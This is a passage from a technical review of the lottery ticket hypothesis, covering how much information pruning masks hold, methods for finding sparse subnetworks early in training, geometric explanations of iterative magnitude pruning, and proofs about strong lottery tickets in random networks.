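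However, a mask may contain information about individual weights even if shuffling it does not reduce accuracy. In the ResNet-20 experiment at a learning rate of 0.1 described earlier, the IMP mask came from trained networks, yet it did no better than a random mask when training started from step 0. The mask may have held useful information that training could not exploit from that starting point. Methods that prune at initialization could fail because their masks lack information about individual weights, because training from initialization cannot exploit it, or for both reasons.

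### Random tickets

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently found that shuffling the mask within each layer does no harm. They also corrupted the data used to choose the mask, giving the images random labels and scrambling their pixels, and then trained the sparse network on the real data. Masks chosen this way by SNIP, GraSP and one-shot lottery ticket pruning worked as well as masks chosen with the real data.

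Su and colleagues then pruned without scores. They noticed that the layer densities produced by existing methods fell with depth, so they set the densities with a simple rule. In a ResNet with L layers, the density of layer l is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), except in the last layer, which keeps 30% of its weights. Within each layer, they randomly chose which weights to keep, and they called the results random tickets.

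On CIFAR-100 with 2% of the weights, a ResNet-32 random ticket reached 60.1% accuracy, compared with 60.2% for a one-shot lottery ticket, 59.3% for GraSP and 48.0% for SNIP. The dense network reached 74.6%. The random ticket did about as well as or better than the other sparse networks that start from initial weights, but all of them were far less accurate than the dense network. The lottery ticket in this comparison was therefore not a winning ticket by the usual definition, so the result doesn't show that the mask is unimportant in winning tickets.

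In networks that kept trained weights, however, accuracy depended on how the weights were arranged within each layer. With learning rate rewinding, ResNet-32 reached 94.1% on CIFAR-10 at 10% density, close to the dense network's 94.6%. Shuffling the weights within each layer without changing the mask lowered this to 92.4%, about the same as the 92.6% of a ticket reset to step 0.

### How much information can a mask hold?

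A bit count shows how little of a mask's capacity these methods use. If a fraction q of the weights survives and any arrangement is possible, a mask can hold up to

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits per weight. At a density of 3.6%, this is 0.173 + 0.051 = 0.224 bits. LeNet-300-100 has 266,200 weights, so its mask can carry about 60,000 bits, or roughly six bits for each weight it keeps. For comparison, the labels of all 60,000 MNIST training images hold about 200,000 bits.

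If shuffling a mask within each layer does not reduce the network's accuracy, the mask is useful only for its layer densities. LeNet has three layers of weights, and recording how many weights remain in each takes at most 43 bits. A SNIP mask could not contain more than 332 bits of information about the labels in any case, because it depends on a single batch of 100 images.

The 60,000 bits are an upper limit on how much information an IMP mask can contain about the data, and the actual amount may be much smaller. Some of the mask's content reflects the random initial weights, and Grosse and Backes's experiments showed that some is also due to SGD noise.

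### The argument of "No Free Prune"

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, argue that whatever a mask learns from the data acts like extra parameters. They define an effective parameter count, which is, up to logarithmic factors,

p_eff = I(m; D) + E‖m‖₁

The first term is the mutual information between the mask m and the training data D, which is the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The second is the average number of weights kept. A mask chosen without data adds nothing to the count, but one that depends heavily on the data can add a lot, so on this view a winning ticket is less sparse than its number of remaining weights suggests.

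Their theorem extends an earlier result by Bubeck and Sellke called the law of robustness. Suppose there are n training examples with d input dimensions, and part of each label is unpredictable noise with variance σ². If a network's average squared error on the training data is at least ε below σ², it must have memorized some of the noise. With high probability, and again up to logarithmic factors, it then satisfies

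Lip(f) ≥ C ε √(nd / p_eff)

where C is a constant. Lip(f) is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it. A small value means a smooth function. A network with too few effective parameters can therefore fit noisy data only by becoming very sensitive to small changes in its input. Quadrupling p_eff halves the minimum sensitivity.

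The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that the inputs come from a mixture of high-dimensional distributions in which smooth functions rarely stray far from their average, a property called isoperimetry. It also assumes that the weights are bounded, that the output changes smoothly with them, and that the labels contain noise, some of which the network fits. Kumar and colleagues consider the last assumption mild for image classifiers, which usually have a lower loss on training images than on test images. They note that it doesn't hold for large language models that see each piece of text only once.

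The theorem limits how smoothly a network can fit noise when its mask was chosen with too little information from the data, but it does not rule out good masks at initialization. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a brute-force search that tries every mask on the training set and picks the best. This search never trains the dense network, but its mask can have high mutual information with the data, so the theorem does not rule out its success. The theorem also does not limit how quickly an algorithm could extract that information, so whether a fast search exists is a separate question of computational hardness.

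A mask with high information content is not necessarily good, because it could encode facts about the data that are useless for training. The theorem concerns smoothness, not test accuracy. Kumar and colleagues assume that a network must be smooth to generalize well, which is plausible but not part of the proof.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. In the full version of the theorem, each kept weight counts as log₂(1 + 60WJ/ε) bits of mask information instead of one, where W limits the range of the weights and J is how fast the output can change with them. If WJ/ε were 1,000, each kept weight would count as about 16 bits. LeNet's 9,600 remaining weights at 3.6% density would then contribute about 152,000 bits, and the mask could add at most 60,000. The mask's contribution would lower the minimum Lipschitz constant by only 15%. At this density, the mask may contain too little information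 to explain the difference in accuracy between IMP and pruning at initialization.

Kumar and colleagues trained small networks on noisy versions of three datasets and measured how much of the training data each network could memorize. Networks with masks from IMP or from magnitude pruning after training memorized more than networks with the same number of weights and masks from SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow. The theory predicts this, but it would also happen if networks with IMP masks were easier to train. They also tracked how closely a network's outputs matched the noise in its labels. The match grew during training and fell after each round of pruning. That measure covers the weights as well as the mask, so it cannot show how much of the information is in the mask. Mutual information itself is practical to compute only for very small networks.

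### Using less data

If a good mask needs information from the data, a small summary might be enough. McDermott and Parhi (2025), in *Finding Stable Subnetworks at Initialization with Dataset Distillation*, ran IMP on 1 to 50 synthetic images per class, which had been optimized so that training on them imitates training on the full dataset. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the resulting masks did as well as those from ordinary IMP reset to step 0, with 150 times fewer training examples.

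Ordinary IMP is a weak baseline here, since it found no winning tickets beyond about 40% sparsity. The synthetic images also come from a compute-intensive optimization on the real data, so having 150 times fewer examples does not mean having 150 times less information. Masks from synthetic and real data worked equally well but overlapped barely more than chance would predict. In two smaller experiments, the synthetic masks produced subnetworks that were stable to SGD noise from step 0, while the dense network and the IMP subnetworks were not.

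McDermott and Parhi used this stability to improve IMP. They first removed 83% of the weights using synthetic data, then continued with ordinary IMP on the real data. On small subsets of ImageNet, this produced winning tickets with a tenth as many weights as those IMP found on its own, without rewinding to a later training step. The result shows that better tickets exist at initialization, but finding them this way still requires training on the full dataset many times.

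### Searching for the whole mask at once

SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow judge each weight separately. This can go wrong when two weights do the same job, because removing either one is harmless but removing both is not. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, search for a complete mask instead:

1. Train the dense network briefly, for 7.5 epochs in the case of ResNet-20, and freeze its weights.
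2. Give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at the target density.
3. Draw soft masks from these probabilities, with most entries close to zero or one. Adjust the probabilities by gradient descent so that the masked network's outputs stay close to the dense network's and the density stays near its target.
4. Keep the weights with the highest probabilities and train the sparse network.

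The results below are for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of its weights remaining. The epoch counts include both finding the mask and training the sparse network.

| Method | Epochs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMP with rewinding | 3,058 | 80.9% |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 320 | 80.3% |
| Concrete Ticket Search, quick version | 180 | 79.0% |
| GEM-MINER | 320 | 77.9% |
| SynFlow | 161 | 70.2% |
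| SNIP | 160 | 67.7% |
| GraSP | 160 | 62.6% |

Concrete Ticket Search nearly matches the accuracy of iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) with about a tenth of the training. At 0.7% density, it reaches 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes, compared with 68.3% in 95 minutes for IMP. Shuffling its masks lowers accuracy, so they contain useful information about individual weights. Shuffling lowered accuracy even for a version that searched at step 0, without any dense training. Frankle and colleagues had wondered whether any method could make useful choices about individual weights at initialization, and this result suggests that one can.

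The search still involves full-size training, though, because each step runs the network with all its weights in place on real training data. The standard version trains the dense network for 7.5 epochs and searches for 160, which together is slightly more than one full training run of the dense network. The quick version searches for only 20 epochs, which reduces the full-size work to about a sixth of a training run. Because both versions go through the whole training set many times, their masks can contain a lot of information about it, and their success is compatible with the theorem in "No Free Prune".

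The method also does not find winning tickets at these densities. The dense ResNet-20 reached 92.1%, more than eleven points above every sparse network in the table. Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that their method cannot yet equal IMP with rewinding at the densities where IMP matches the dense network. On ImageNet, the dense ResNet-50 scored 74.8%. With 10% of the weights, their method reached 66.3% in 20.7 hours, while IMP reached 71.3% in 35.2 hours, even though they had shortened IMP by removing over half of the remaining weights in each round.

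An experiment by Arora and Teuscher helps explain why GraSP does badly. They used their search to make the gradient as long as possible, and it produced much longer gradients than GraSP does, but the resulting tickets were poor. The problem is therefore the goal itself, not just GraSP's approximate way of pursuing it.

### Pruning during a single training run

Another way to avoid repeated training is to prune while the network learns. In *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning*, Qureshi, Benhidour and colleagues (2026) start with a dense network and permanently remove the smallest remaining weights after each epoch until the network reaches the target sparsity. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs of 200 epochs.

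| Density | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95.27% |
| 20% | 95.24% |
| 10% | 95.06% |
| 5% | 93.86% |

This is a strong result for a single run. At 27% density, choosing the weights at random instead lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 92.4%, so the choice of weights matters.

Qureshi and colleagues also report a gain of 4.6 points over the lottery ticket method, but they compare their result with the 90.5% that Frankle and Carbin published for a ResNet-20 they had mislabelled as ResNet-18. A real ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, about forty times as many as the ResNet-20, and this difference in size could account for most of the gain.

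The method needs one complete training run and no separate search. When sparsity rises steadily from zero to 80%, the network has 60% of its weights on average. This could save at most 40% of the arithmetic of dense training, and only on hardware that can skip scattered zeros. The ResNet-18 mask is not final until the last epoch, so it can reflect almost everything the network has learned. The surviving weights are never reset to their initial values, so the experiment does not test whether the final mask and the original initial weights would have formed a winning ticket.

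## Why does iterative magnitude pruning find winning tickets?

It is not obvious why a mask chosen at the end of training should help a network near the beginning, or why IMP needs so many rounds to find it. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the most detailed explanation in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They asked what information the mask provides to the rewound network, how SGD uses it, why pruning has to be gradual, and why retraining makes further pruning possible. They ran experiments with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with four runs of each.

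The very sparse matching networks in these experiments all started from partly trained weights. On the two CIFAR datasets, the rewinding point was 3–4% of the way through training. On ImageNet, it was step 5,000 of 15,970, almost a third of the way. The account therefore applies to tickets found after some dense training and does not by itself explain winning tickets at initialization.

### A path of low error between rounds

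Each setting of a network's D weights is a point in a D-dimensional space. A mask that keeps d weights confines training to a d-dimensional subspace where the removed weights are zero. At high sparsity, SGD finds no matching network in most of these subspaces, which is why random masks fail.

Paul and colleagues compared the trained networks from successive rounds of IMP to see what is different about its subspaces. When both networks matched the dense network's accuracy, test error did not rise along the straight line between their weights. When they rewound the weights too early, to step 0 or 250 on CIFAR-10 or to step 1,250 on ImageNet, successive networks at high sparsity fell short of the dense network's accuracy, and error rose along the line between them. With later rewinding, this rise first appeared at about the sparsity where the networks stopped matching the dense network's accuracy.

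Paul and colleagues concluded that a successful mask picks out a subspace that passes through the low-error region around the previous solution. In early rounds, the pruned network is still inside this region before retraining. In later rounds, pruning takes it outside and retraining brings it back, until eventually retraining no longer can. This result links networks of different sparsities, which extends Evci and colleagues' finding that tickets relearn the pruned solution.

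On ImageNet, an error barrier lies on the straight line between the earliest matching solutions and the last, so the low-error path connecting them must bend. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a small barrier also separates the dense network from the first pruned one. Paul and colleagues argue that a network with 80% of its weights still has many good solutions available, so the first round of pruning and retraining doesn't need to return to the dense network's solution.

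*Sparse Weight Averaging with Multiple Particles for Iterative Magnitude Pruning* (2023) describes earlier work that uses this connection by averaging the tickets from consecutive rounds to get a single, stronger sparse network. The averaging would not work if a high barrier lay between the tickets.

The evidence about failed rounds is weaker. When a round fails, SGD ends up outside the low-error region, but the mask's subspace may still intersect that region at points SGD didn't reach.

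### Returning after a perturbation

A good subspace is useful only if training can reach the good part of it. The next mask also changes the starting point, because it sets a further 20% of the rewound weights to zero. Paul and colleagues tested whether SGD tolerates a change of this size:

1. Take the rewound network with its current mask, and measure how far the next mask would move its weights.
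2. Move the weights the same distance in a random direction instead.
3. Train the network from there.
4. Measure the error halfway between the result and the solution from the current round.

In the rounds where IMP found matching networks, neither the random move nor the actual pruning produced a barrier. This stability is stronger than resistance to SGD noise, since the starting weights change as well as the data order. It explains how a mask can be useful early in training, because the network returns to the same region even after the mask moves its starting point.

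The dense network was again an exception, because a random move sent it to a different region, with a much higher barrier than pruning produced. An IMP mask therefore disturbs the dense network less than a random move of the same length, but Paul and colleagues do not explain why.

In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) provide further evidence that stability matters. A more stable training method let them rewind large networks all the way to initialization. Their tickets returned to the same regions as before, though not necessarily to the same basin (valley) of the loss. They concluded that IMP could not have found these tickets without first training the dense network.

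### How large a cut can be

To explain why pruning has to be gradual, Paul and colleagues used a result from *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* (Larsen, Fort and colleagues, 2021), a paper on when a random subspace contains a point with low loss.

Two randomly placed flat subspaces of a D-dimensional space generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least D. In three dimensions, a plane and a line almost always meet, while two lines almost always miss. A low-loss region isn't a flat subspace, but a theorem Yehoram Gordon published in 1988 lets us give the region an effective dimension that plays a similar role. This dimension depends on how large the region looks from the starting point. Larsen and colleagues compare the search to looking in a random direction for the moon, which you are more likely to see if you are closer to it.

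The effective dimension follows in four steps:

1. Approximate the loss near its minimum by a quadratic bowl. Moving a distance x in direction i raises the loss by ½λ_i x², where λ_i is an eigenvalue of the Hessian and measures the curvature in that direction.
2. Allow the loss to rise by at most ε. The allowed region is an ellipsoid whose radius r_i in direction i satisfies ½λ_i r_i² = ε, so r_i² = 2ε/λ_i. The flatter the direction, the larger the radius.
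3. View the ellipsoid from a starting point at distance R from the minimum. Projected onto a sphere of radius 1 around that point, the radius r_i shrinks to about r_i / √(R² + r_i²).
4. Square these projected radii and add them up to get the effective dimension.

A random subspace of dimension d through the starting point therefore meets the low-loss region with high probability if

d > D − Σ r_i² / (R² + r_i²)

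For a round of pruning, D is the number of weights before the cut, and R is the distance that the cut moves the network, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of the removed weights. Removing a fraction f leaves d = (1 − f)D, so the condition becomes

f < (1/D) Σ r_i² / (R² + r_i²)

Each direction adds between 0 and 1 to the sum. It adds nearly 1 if the low-loss region extends much further than R in that direction, and nearly 0 if it is much narrower. Step 3 slightly underestimates how large the ellipsoid looks, especially from close up, so the true limit on f is somewhat higher than the formula gives.

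### An example with 1,000 weights

Suppose D is 1,000 and R is fixed. Let 500 directions be flat, with r² = 9R², and 500 sharp, with r² = R²/9. Each flat direction adds 9/10 and each sharp one adds 1/10, for a total of 450 + 50 = 500. A random subspace then needs more than 1,000 − 500 = 500 dimensions, so pruning can remove up to 50% of the weights. With only 100 flat directions and 900 sharp ones, the total is 90 + 90 = 180, and the limit falls to 18%.

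In practice, the distance R that pruning moves the network grows with the fraction of weights removed. When the weights are chosen at random, R² is roughly proportional to that fraction. If the R in the example is the distance for a 50% cut, smaller cuts have a smaller R, and the limit with 100 flat directions is about 26% instead of 18%.

Magnitude pruning keeps R much smaller than random pruning does. If the weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the smallest fifth account for only 0.4% of the sum of the squared weights, compared with 20% for a random fifth. Removing the smallest fifth therefore moves the network only about a seventh as far as removing a random fifth.

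Paul and colleagues estimated the Hessian eigenvalues of ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 at several rounds, then tested pruning cuts from 10% to 90%. From the eigenvalues, the formula predicted fairly well how large a cut random pruning could make before it stopped producing matching networks. The largest workable cut shrank in later rounds because the error surface became sharper. On this account, pruning to a high sparsity in one step fails because the cut is too large for the curvature of the error surface.

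They also used the idea to speed up IMP. In each round, their rule prunes as many weights as it can while keeping the training loss within a set tolerance, and always at least 20%. It reduced ResNet-18 to 9% density on CIFAR-100 in seven rounds instead of eleven, with no loss of accuracy. The gain on ImageNet was moderate, because 20% was already close to the best cut in the early rounds.

Other measurements do not show the same steady increase in curvature. Saleem, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis and Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, added up the logarithms of the 100 largest Hessian eigenvalues for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The total fell from 415 for the dense network to 373 after five rounds, then rose to 409 after ten. Bain (2021), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets*, plotted the loss around LeNet-5 tickets and found that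 it flattened as pruning continued. The formula depends on all directions, whereas Bain's plots show only two random ones and Saleem and colleagues' totals cover only the 100 sharpest. Even so, these results make it less certain that sharpening ends IMP in every network.

### Weight rewinding, learning rate rewinding and fine-tuning

After a cut, a network can retrain in several ways. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, compared three of them:

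| Method | Starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Final trained values | Small and constant |
| Weight rewinding | Values from earlier in training | Original schedule from that point |
| Learning rate rewinding | Final trained values | Original schedule again |

"Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning" tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and the translation network GNMT. Weight rewinding and learning rate rewinding both beat fine-tuning when retraining lasted between 25% and 90% as long as the original training. Learning rate rewinding did at least as well as weight rewinding in every case, though the two were close except in very sparse versions of GNMT. After eight rounds of pruning and 810 epochs in total, learning rate rewinding produced a ResNet-50 that matched the dense network on ImageNet with 16.8% of the weights.

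Fine-tuning and learning rate rewinding start from the same weights, so the advantage of rewinding must come from the learning rate. Renda and colleagues did not investigate how the learning rate helps. But Mikler's *Reproducibility Study* (2021) found that learning rate rewinding can make results worse on large architectures.

Paul and colleagues proposed that retraining serves to supply new small weights. After either kind of rewinding, the network again had many weights close to zero. After fine-tuning it had fewer, so the next pruning step had to remove larger weights and move the network further in weight space.

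Suppose the weights are normally distributed, the first cut removes the smallest fifth of them, and the rest don't change. The next cut then removes weights whose squares add up to five times as much as the squares of those removed first, and R more than doubles. If retraining instead restores the original distribution, the second cut moves the network no further, relative to the size of its weights, than the first did.

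However, Paul and colleagues turned off weight decay during fine-tuning. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so turning it off could explain some of the shortage of small weights. A fairer comparison would use the same weight decay for all three methods.

Saleem and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning leaves the network too close to the damaged solution, while the higher learning rate of rewinding lets it escape to a better one. Their fine-tuned networks did end in sharper regions of the loss landscape than the rewound ones, but they also trained for only 40 epochs, about a quarter as long. The two explanations are compatible, because a high learning rate could both move the network to a better solution and produce new small weights. Neither explains why learning rate rewinding can beat weight rewinding. Gadhikar and Burkholz's results on learned signs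 are better evidence on that question.

Qureshi and colleagues argue that their success with pruning during a single training run challenges the need to retrain fully after every cut. Their method still makes many small cuts with training in between, so it is consistent with Paul and colleagues' explanation of why pruning has to be gradual.

### A mask is not a random subspace

The formula assumes the mask's subspace has a random orientation, but the real one lines up with the individual weights, which changes its distance from the old solution. Setting weights to zero puts the network at the point in the mask's subspace nearest to that solution, so every other point in the subspace is at least R away. A random subspace through the same point would contain closer points, the nearest typically only 0.45R away if the subspace kept 80% of the dimensions.

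In this respect, the formula overestimates how easy it is to reach the low-error region. Yet magnitude pruning sometimes succeeded after removing more weights than the formula allowed, even when the calculation used magnitude pruning's smaller R. IMP's choice of weights must therefore have some advantage that the random model omits.

For a quadratic surface, there is also an exact test of a particular mask. Let u be the list of removed weights, and let the kept weights adjust to compensate for the loss of u. The mask's subspace meets the low-loss region if

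½ uᵀ (H_rr − H_rk H_kk⁻¹ H_kr) u ≤ ε

Here H_rr is the part of the Hessian for the removed weights, H_kk is the part for the kept weights, and H_rk and H_kr are the cross terms between the two groups. Checking the condition requires the full Hessian because it includes these cross terms, which Hassibi and Stork restored. The random model requires only the distribution of the eigenvalues, which is much easier to estimate, but it loses all information about which weights the mask removes.

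Both conditions rely on the bowl-shaped approximation holding as far away as the pruned network, which is doubtful for large cuts. They also require measuring the curvature, so they cannot be used to predict from the architecture and data alone how far a network can be pruned. Paul and colleagues used pruning experiments in the fourth round to help set the tolerance ε, so their test is not fully independent of the results it predicts. Even if the subspace contains a good point, neither condition establishes whether SGD will find it.

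In *How Sparse Can We Prune A Deep Network*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report that the limits predicted by Paul and colleagues fit poorly in some cases. They attribute the poor fit to errors in estimating the smallest eigenvalues, which matter because the flattest directions add most to the sum. With a better estimate and a theorem that gives both upper and lower limits, they predicted the lowest workable density for eight combinations of network and dataset to within 0.6 percentage points. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the predicted and actual densities were both 0.8%. For ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, the predicted density was 3.9% and the actual density was 4.3%.

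The agreement is less impressive than it looks because Zhang and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which made most of them almost zero before pruning. Removing those weights barely changes the network, so making the prediction is mostly a matter of counting the weights that are still well above zero in size. They then pruned in a single cut, without rewinding, so the experiment shows how many weights a trained network can lose, but not whether the rest could train again from early values. It does support one part of the geometric account, that a single cut can reach a very high sparsity if training has already made R small.

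### Why do small weights lie along flat directions?

Paul and colleagues attributed magnitude pruning's advantage over random pruning to the direction in which it moves the network. They plotted the error as they moved a network towards two pruned versions of itself, one without its smallest 20% of weights and one without a random 20%. The error rose more slowly towards the version without the smallest weights. Magnitude pruning therefore achieves some of what Optimal Brain Damage was designed to do, without calculating any curvature. Paul and colleagues left open why small weights correspond to flat directions.

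Weight decay is a simple candidate. Suppose the loss would be lowest with a certain weight at the value a, and has curvature λ around that point. Weight decay of strength μ adds a penalty of ½μw², and the sum of the two is lowest at

w = a λ / (λ + μ)

The weight keeps 90% of the value a if λ is nine times μ, but only 10% if λ is a ninth of μ. So weight decay shrinks a weight most where the loss is flat. Paul and colleagues used weight decay in all three of their training recipes. The calculation leaves out interactions between weights, and the explanation needs a direct test in networks trained without weight decay.

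Without weight decay, the connection could be reversed. Xu (2026) derives in *Spectral Edge Dynamics* that if the gradients are about equally strong in all directions, training moves a network furthest in the directions of low curvature. Flat directions would then tend to produce large weights.

Bebchuk and Shavit suggest another explanation, based on learned features. In their toy model, the size of a weight becomes a good guide to its importance only later in training, because training enlarges the weights that belong to useful features. The weights that stay small would then be those not used by any feature, so removing them would do little harm. This fits IMP's practice of choosing the mask at the end of training, but the evidence comes from one very small network.

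Saleem and colleagues dispute that small weights lie along the flattest directions. They found that removing slightly larger weights sharpened the minimum much more than removing the smallest ones did. They reasoned that if the smallest weights were in the flattest directions, removing them should have had the larger effect. But their measure covers only the 100 sharpest directions, so it provides little evidence about flat ones. Paul and colleagues also claim only that small weights lie along flatter directions than random weights do, not that they lie along the flattest.

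### Barriers in the training loss

Saleem and colleagues mainly object to the claim that a low-error path connects the solutions from successive rounds. They used the same network, dataset and rewinding step as Paul and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, but measured training loss instead of test error. They found a barrier between every pair of successive solutions, and got similar results with VGG-16.

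Both findings can be correct. Error counts only wrong answers, while loss also depends on how confident the network is in the right ones. If the probability a network gives to an image's correct class falls from 99.9% to 90%, the loss on that image rises about a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.105, but the answer is still correct. Saleem and colleagues also found that the solutions all lie within one larger connected region of fairly low loss. The barriers between them are small compared with the barrier to a network that restarts from new random weights.

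They argue that the barriers must exist, because otherwise SGD would have gone straight to the sparser solution. But SGD could miss that solution even without a barrier, because it also needs a gradient that pushes it there. A low-loss region can contain a sparse solution along with a vast number of equally good dense ones.

Their own explanation is that each sparse solution is hard to find in the larger space because the loss rises steeply in some directions around it. Pruning removes those directions, and SGD can then find the solution. As evidence, they show that each round's solution is flatter than the next round's in the space before pruning, and that the order reverses after pruning. But SGD found each solution by training in its own space, so a solution brought in from another space would probably be less flat there anyway. The first round of VGG-16 also went against the pattern,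 as the sparser solution was slightly flatter even before pruning.

Their result for one-shot pruning is harder to reconcile with Paul and colleagues' account. When they pruned ResNet-20 to about 11% density in one step and then rewound it, the network ended in the same connected region of low training loss as the IMP solutions, but at a sharper point and with lower accuracy. A single large cut can therefore produce a worse network without moving it out of that region.

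## Do the strong lottery ticket theorems explain the effect?

Unlike the explanations of IMP in the previous section, another line of theory involves no training. A strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork of a random network that performs well with all its weights left at their random values. Researchers have proved that wide enough random networks contain such subnetworks, and some presented this as a proof of the lottery ticket hypothesis. The theorems now cover many kinds of network, but they explain little about why the tickets that IMP finds train so well.

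### An accurate subnetwork with random weights

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) reported the best-known strong ticket in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* They found a subnetwork of a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50 that had fewer weights than a trained ResNet-34 and was as accurate on ImageNet. They trained none of the network's parameters, not even those in the first and last layers or the normalization layers. On CIFAR-10, the subnetworks caught up with trained dense networks in accuracy as the random networks became wider and deeper.

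Their search method, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. After each batch it updates all the scores, including those of the weights it left out:

s_uv ← s_uv − α (∂L/∂I_v) w_uv Z_u

w_uv is the weight from neuron u to neuron v, Z_u is the output of u, I_v is the total input to v, and α is a learning rate. The score rises when the connection would move v's input in the direction that lowers the loss, so a weight that starts outside the subnetwork can enter it later. Zhou and colleagues' earlier search drew a new random mask at every step, and Ramanujan and colleagues suspected this made the gradients unstable.

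They conjectured that any sufficiently overparameterized random network contains an untrained subnetwork as accurate as a trained network of the same size. Their argument was informal. If q is the tiny probability that a given subnetwork comes close enough to a good network, and S is the number of subnetworks, then the chance that none is good is roughly (1 − q)^S. This approaches zero as the network widens because S grows so fast. But the formula treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share many weights, and it doesn't show how wide the network has to be.

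### Building a trained network from random weights

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gave the first proof with a definite bound on the width. They compare the random network with a target, which is any network F with l layers and n neurons per layer. The inputs have d dimensions and a length of at most 1. Each layer of the target has small weights and cannot make its input vector longer. Take a random network with 2l layers, weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a width that is polynomial in d, n, l, 1/ε and log(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, it contains a subnetwork G̃ for which

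|G̃(x) − F(x)| ≤ ε for every input x

The proof imitates the target one weight at a time. Write σ(z) for max(z, 0), the function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

1. A weight w turns an input x into wx, and wx = σ(wx) − σ(−wx).
2. Two neurons in an extra layer can therefore stand in for one weight. One needs an incoming weight near w and an outgoing weight near 1. The other needs an incoming weight near −w and an outgoing weight near −1.
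3. A random neuron has both of the required values to within ε with a probability of at least ε²/4. Among (4/ε²) log(2/δ) random neurons, both kinds are present with probability at least 1 − δ. The mask keeps those two and removes the rest.
4. Repeating this for every weight copies a whole layer, and stacking the copies gives the full network. Each target layer takes up two random layers, which is why the random network is twice as deep.

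With ε and δ both at 0.01, step 3 requires about 212,000 random neurons to approximate a single weight to within 0.02. Errors also add up across the network, so each weight has to be more accurate than the final output. In *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need*, Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020) calculate the full width this proof requires. For a target with three layers of 100 neurons, and the same ε and δ, their formula gives about 10¹⁸ neurons in each extra layer, so the theorem confirms the conjecture for networks too large to build.

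### Removing whole neurons

The construction depends on removing individual weights. Malach and colleagues also studied masks that can remove only entire neurons. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that pruning neurons is only as powerful as a random features model, in which the hidden layer keeps its random weights and training adjusts only the output weights.

Training the output weights can do anything that removing neurons can, because removing a neuron is the same as setting its output weight to zero. Conversely, suppose that a random features model can solve the task, and that one wide network contains many random copies of it side by side. If pruning keeps a neuron in each copy only when its random output weight is near the value that training would have chosen, the average over all the copies approximates the trained model, up to a constant factor.

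With normally distributed inputs, random features cannot approximate even a single ordinary neuron unless the number of features or the size of the output weights grows exponentially with the input dimension. Neuron pruning has the same limitation, while weight pruning needs only a polynomial number of random weights. Neuron pruning can still fit a finite set of training examples under mild conditions, and Malach and colleagues describe a simple polynomial-time method for choosing the neurons. Their method first trains the output weights to decide which neurons to keep, so the information about the task still comes from training.

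### Adding up random weights

Malach and colleagues' proof needs so many neurons because it requires a single random number close to each target weight. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SUBSETSUM* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) instead approximates each weight with a sum of several random numbers. Suppose the target weight is 0.37 and the random numbers are 0.62, −0.41, 0.18, 0.83 and −0.27. The closest single number is 0.18, which is off by 0.19. But 0.62 − 0.27 = 0.35, which is off by only 0.02.

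Five numbers have 32 subsets, and each additional number doubles the count. Finding a single number within ε of a target takes about 1/ε random draws, but finding a subset whose sum is that close takes only a constant times log(1/ε) draws. George Lueker proved this in 1998, and showed that the same collection of numbers is very likely to work for every target between −½ and ½ at once.

Pensia and colleagues adapted Lueker's theorem to neural networks. Each input gets its own group of intermediate neurons, and every neuron in the next layer picks its own subset from that group. Because the next layer's neurons share the groups, a target of width d and depth l needs a random network of depth 2l and width

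C d log(d²l / min(ε, δ))

where C is a constant. For the example with three layers of 100 neurons, this is about 1,500 times C, compared with 10¹⁸ before. With high probability, a single random network of this size contains a good imitation of every target in the class.

The logarithm also removes the need to restrict how much the target's layers can stretch their inputs. Without that restriction, errors can grow from layer to layer, and Orseau and colleagues calculate that in the worst case each weight in the same example would have to be accurate to about 10⁻¹². Drawing single numbers until one is that close is hopeless, but writing a weight to that accuracy takes only about 40 binary digits. Orseau and colleagues had independently found a logarithmic method that builds each weight from pieces of decreasing size, much like binary digits. Their random weights come from an unusual distribution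 with many values near zero, and their network has to be about d times as wide as Pensia and colleagues'.

Pensia and colleagues also showed that the logarithm is unavoidable. A network with P weights has 2^P masks, so pruning can produce at most 2^P different functions. The d-by-d matrices that a target layer might contain include roughly (1/ε)^(d²) that differ noticeably at tolerance ε. A random network that has at least an even chance of imitating any given one of them therefore needs

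P ≥ c d² log(1/ε)

for some constant c. For two-layer networks, this means a width of at least d log(1/ε), up to a constant. The argument holds for any distribution of random weights. However, it matches the upper bound only when the depth is fixed, because a deeper network might represent more functions with the same number of weights.

### How sparse can a strong ticket be?

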